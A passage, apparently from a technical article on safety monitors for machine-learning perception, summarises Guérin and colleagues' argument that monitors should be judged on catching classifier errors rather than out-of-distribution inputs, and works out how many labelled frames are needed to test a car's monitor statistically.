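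Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, reply that a monitor only has to catch the inputs that the main system gets wrong, not every unfamiliar input. Their example is a classifier whose accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when they brightened the images. If a monitor received 1,000 original and 1,000 brightened images and rejected exactly the brightened ones, its out-of-distribution detection would be perfect, but it would catch only 196 of the classifier's 259 errors and would discard 804 correct answers.

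Guérin and colleagues also compared six monitors in 54 combinations of test set and network and found that OOD results don't reliably show which monitor is best at catching errors. Their proposed definition of the task is better, and testers who use it don't have to decide how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar.

Testing a monitor still involves some circularity, because testers need examples of the failures that will occur in use. They could find these by labelling frames drawn at random from the operational profile. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of failures, they need about 60 failures, and the monitor must catch them all. If the main system fails on one frame in 10,000, they must label about 600,000 independent frames. With these figures, the car would have at most one undetected failure per 200,000 frames. Testers could demonstrate that rate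 directly by testing the main system and the monitor together, which also takes about 600,000 frames.
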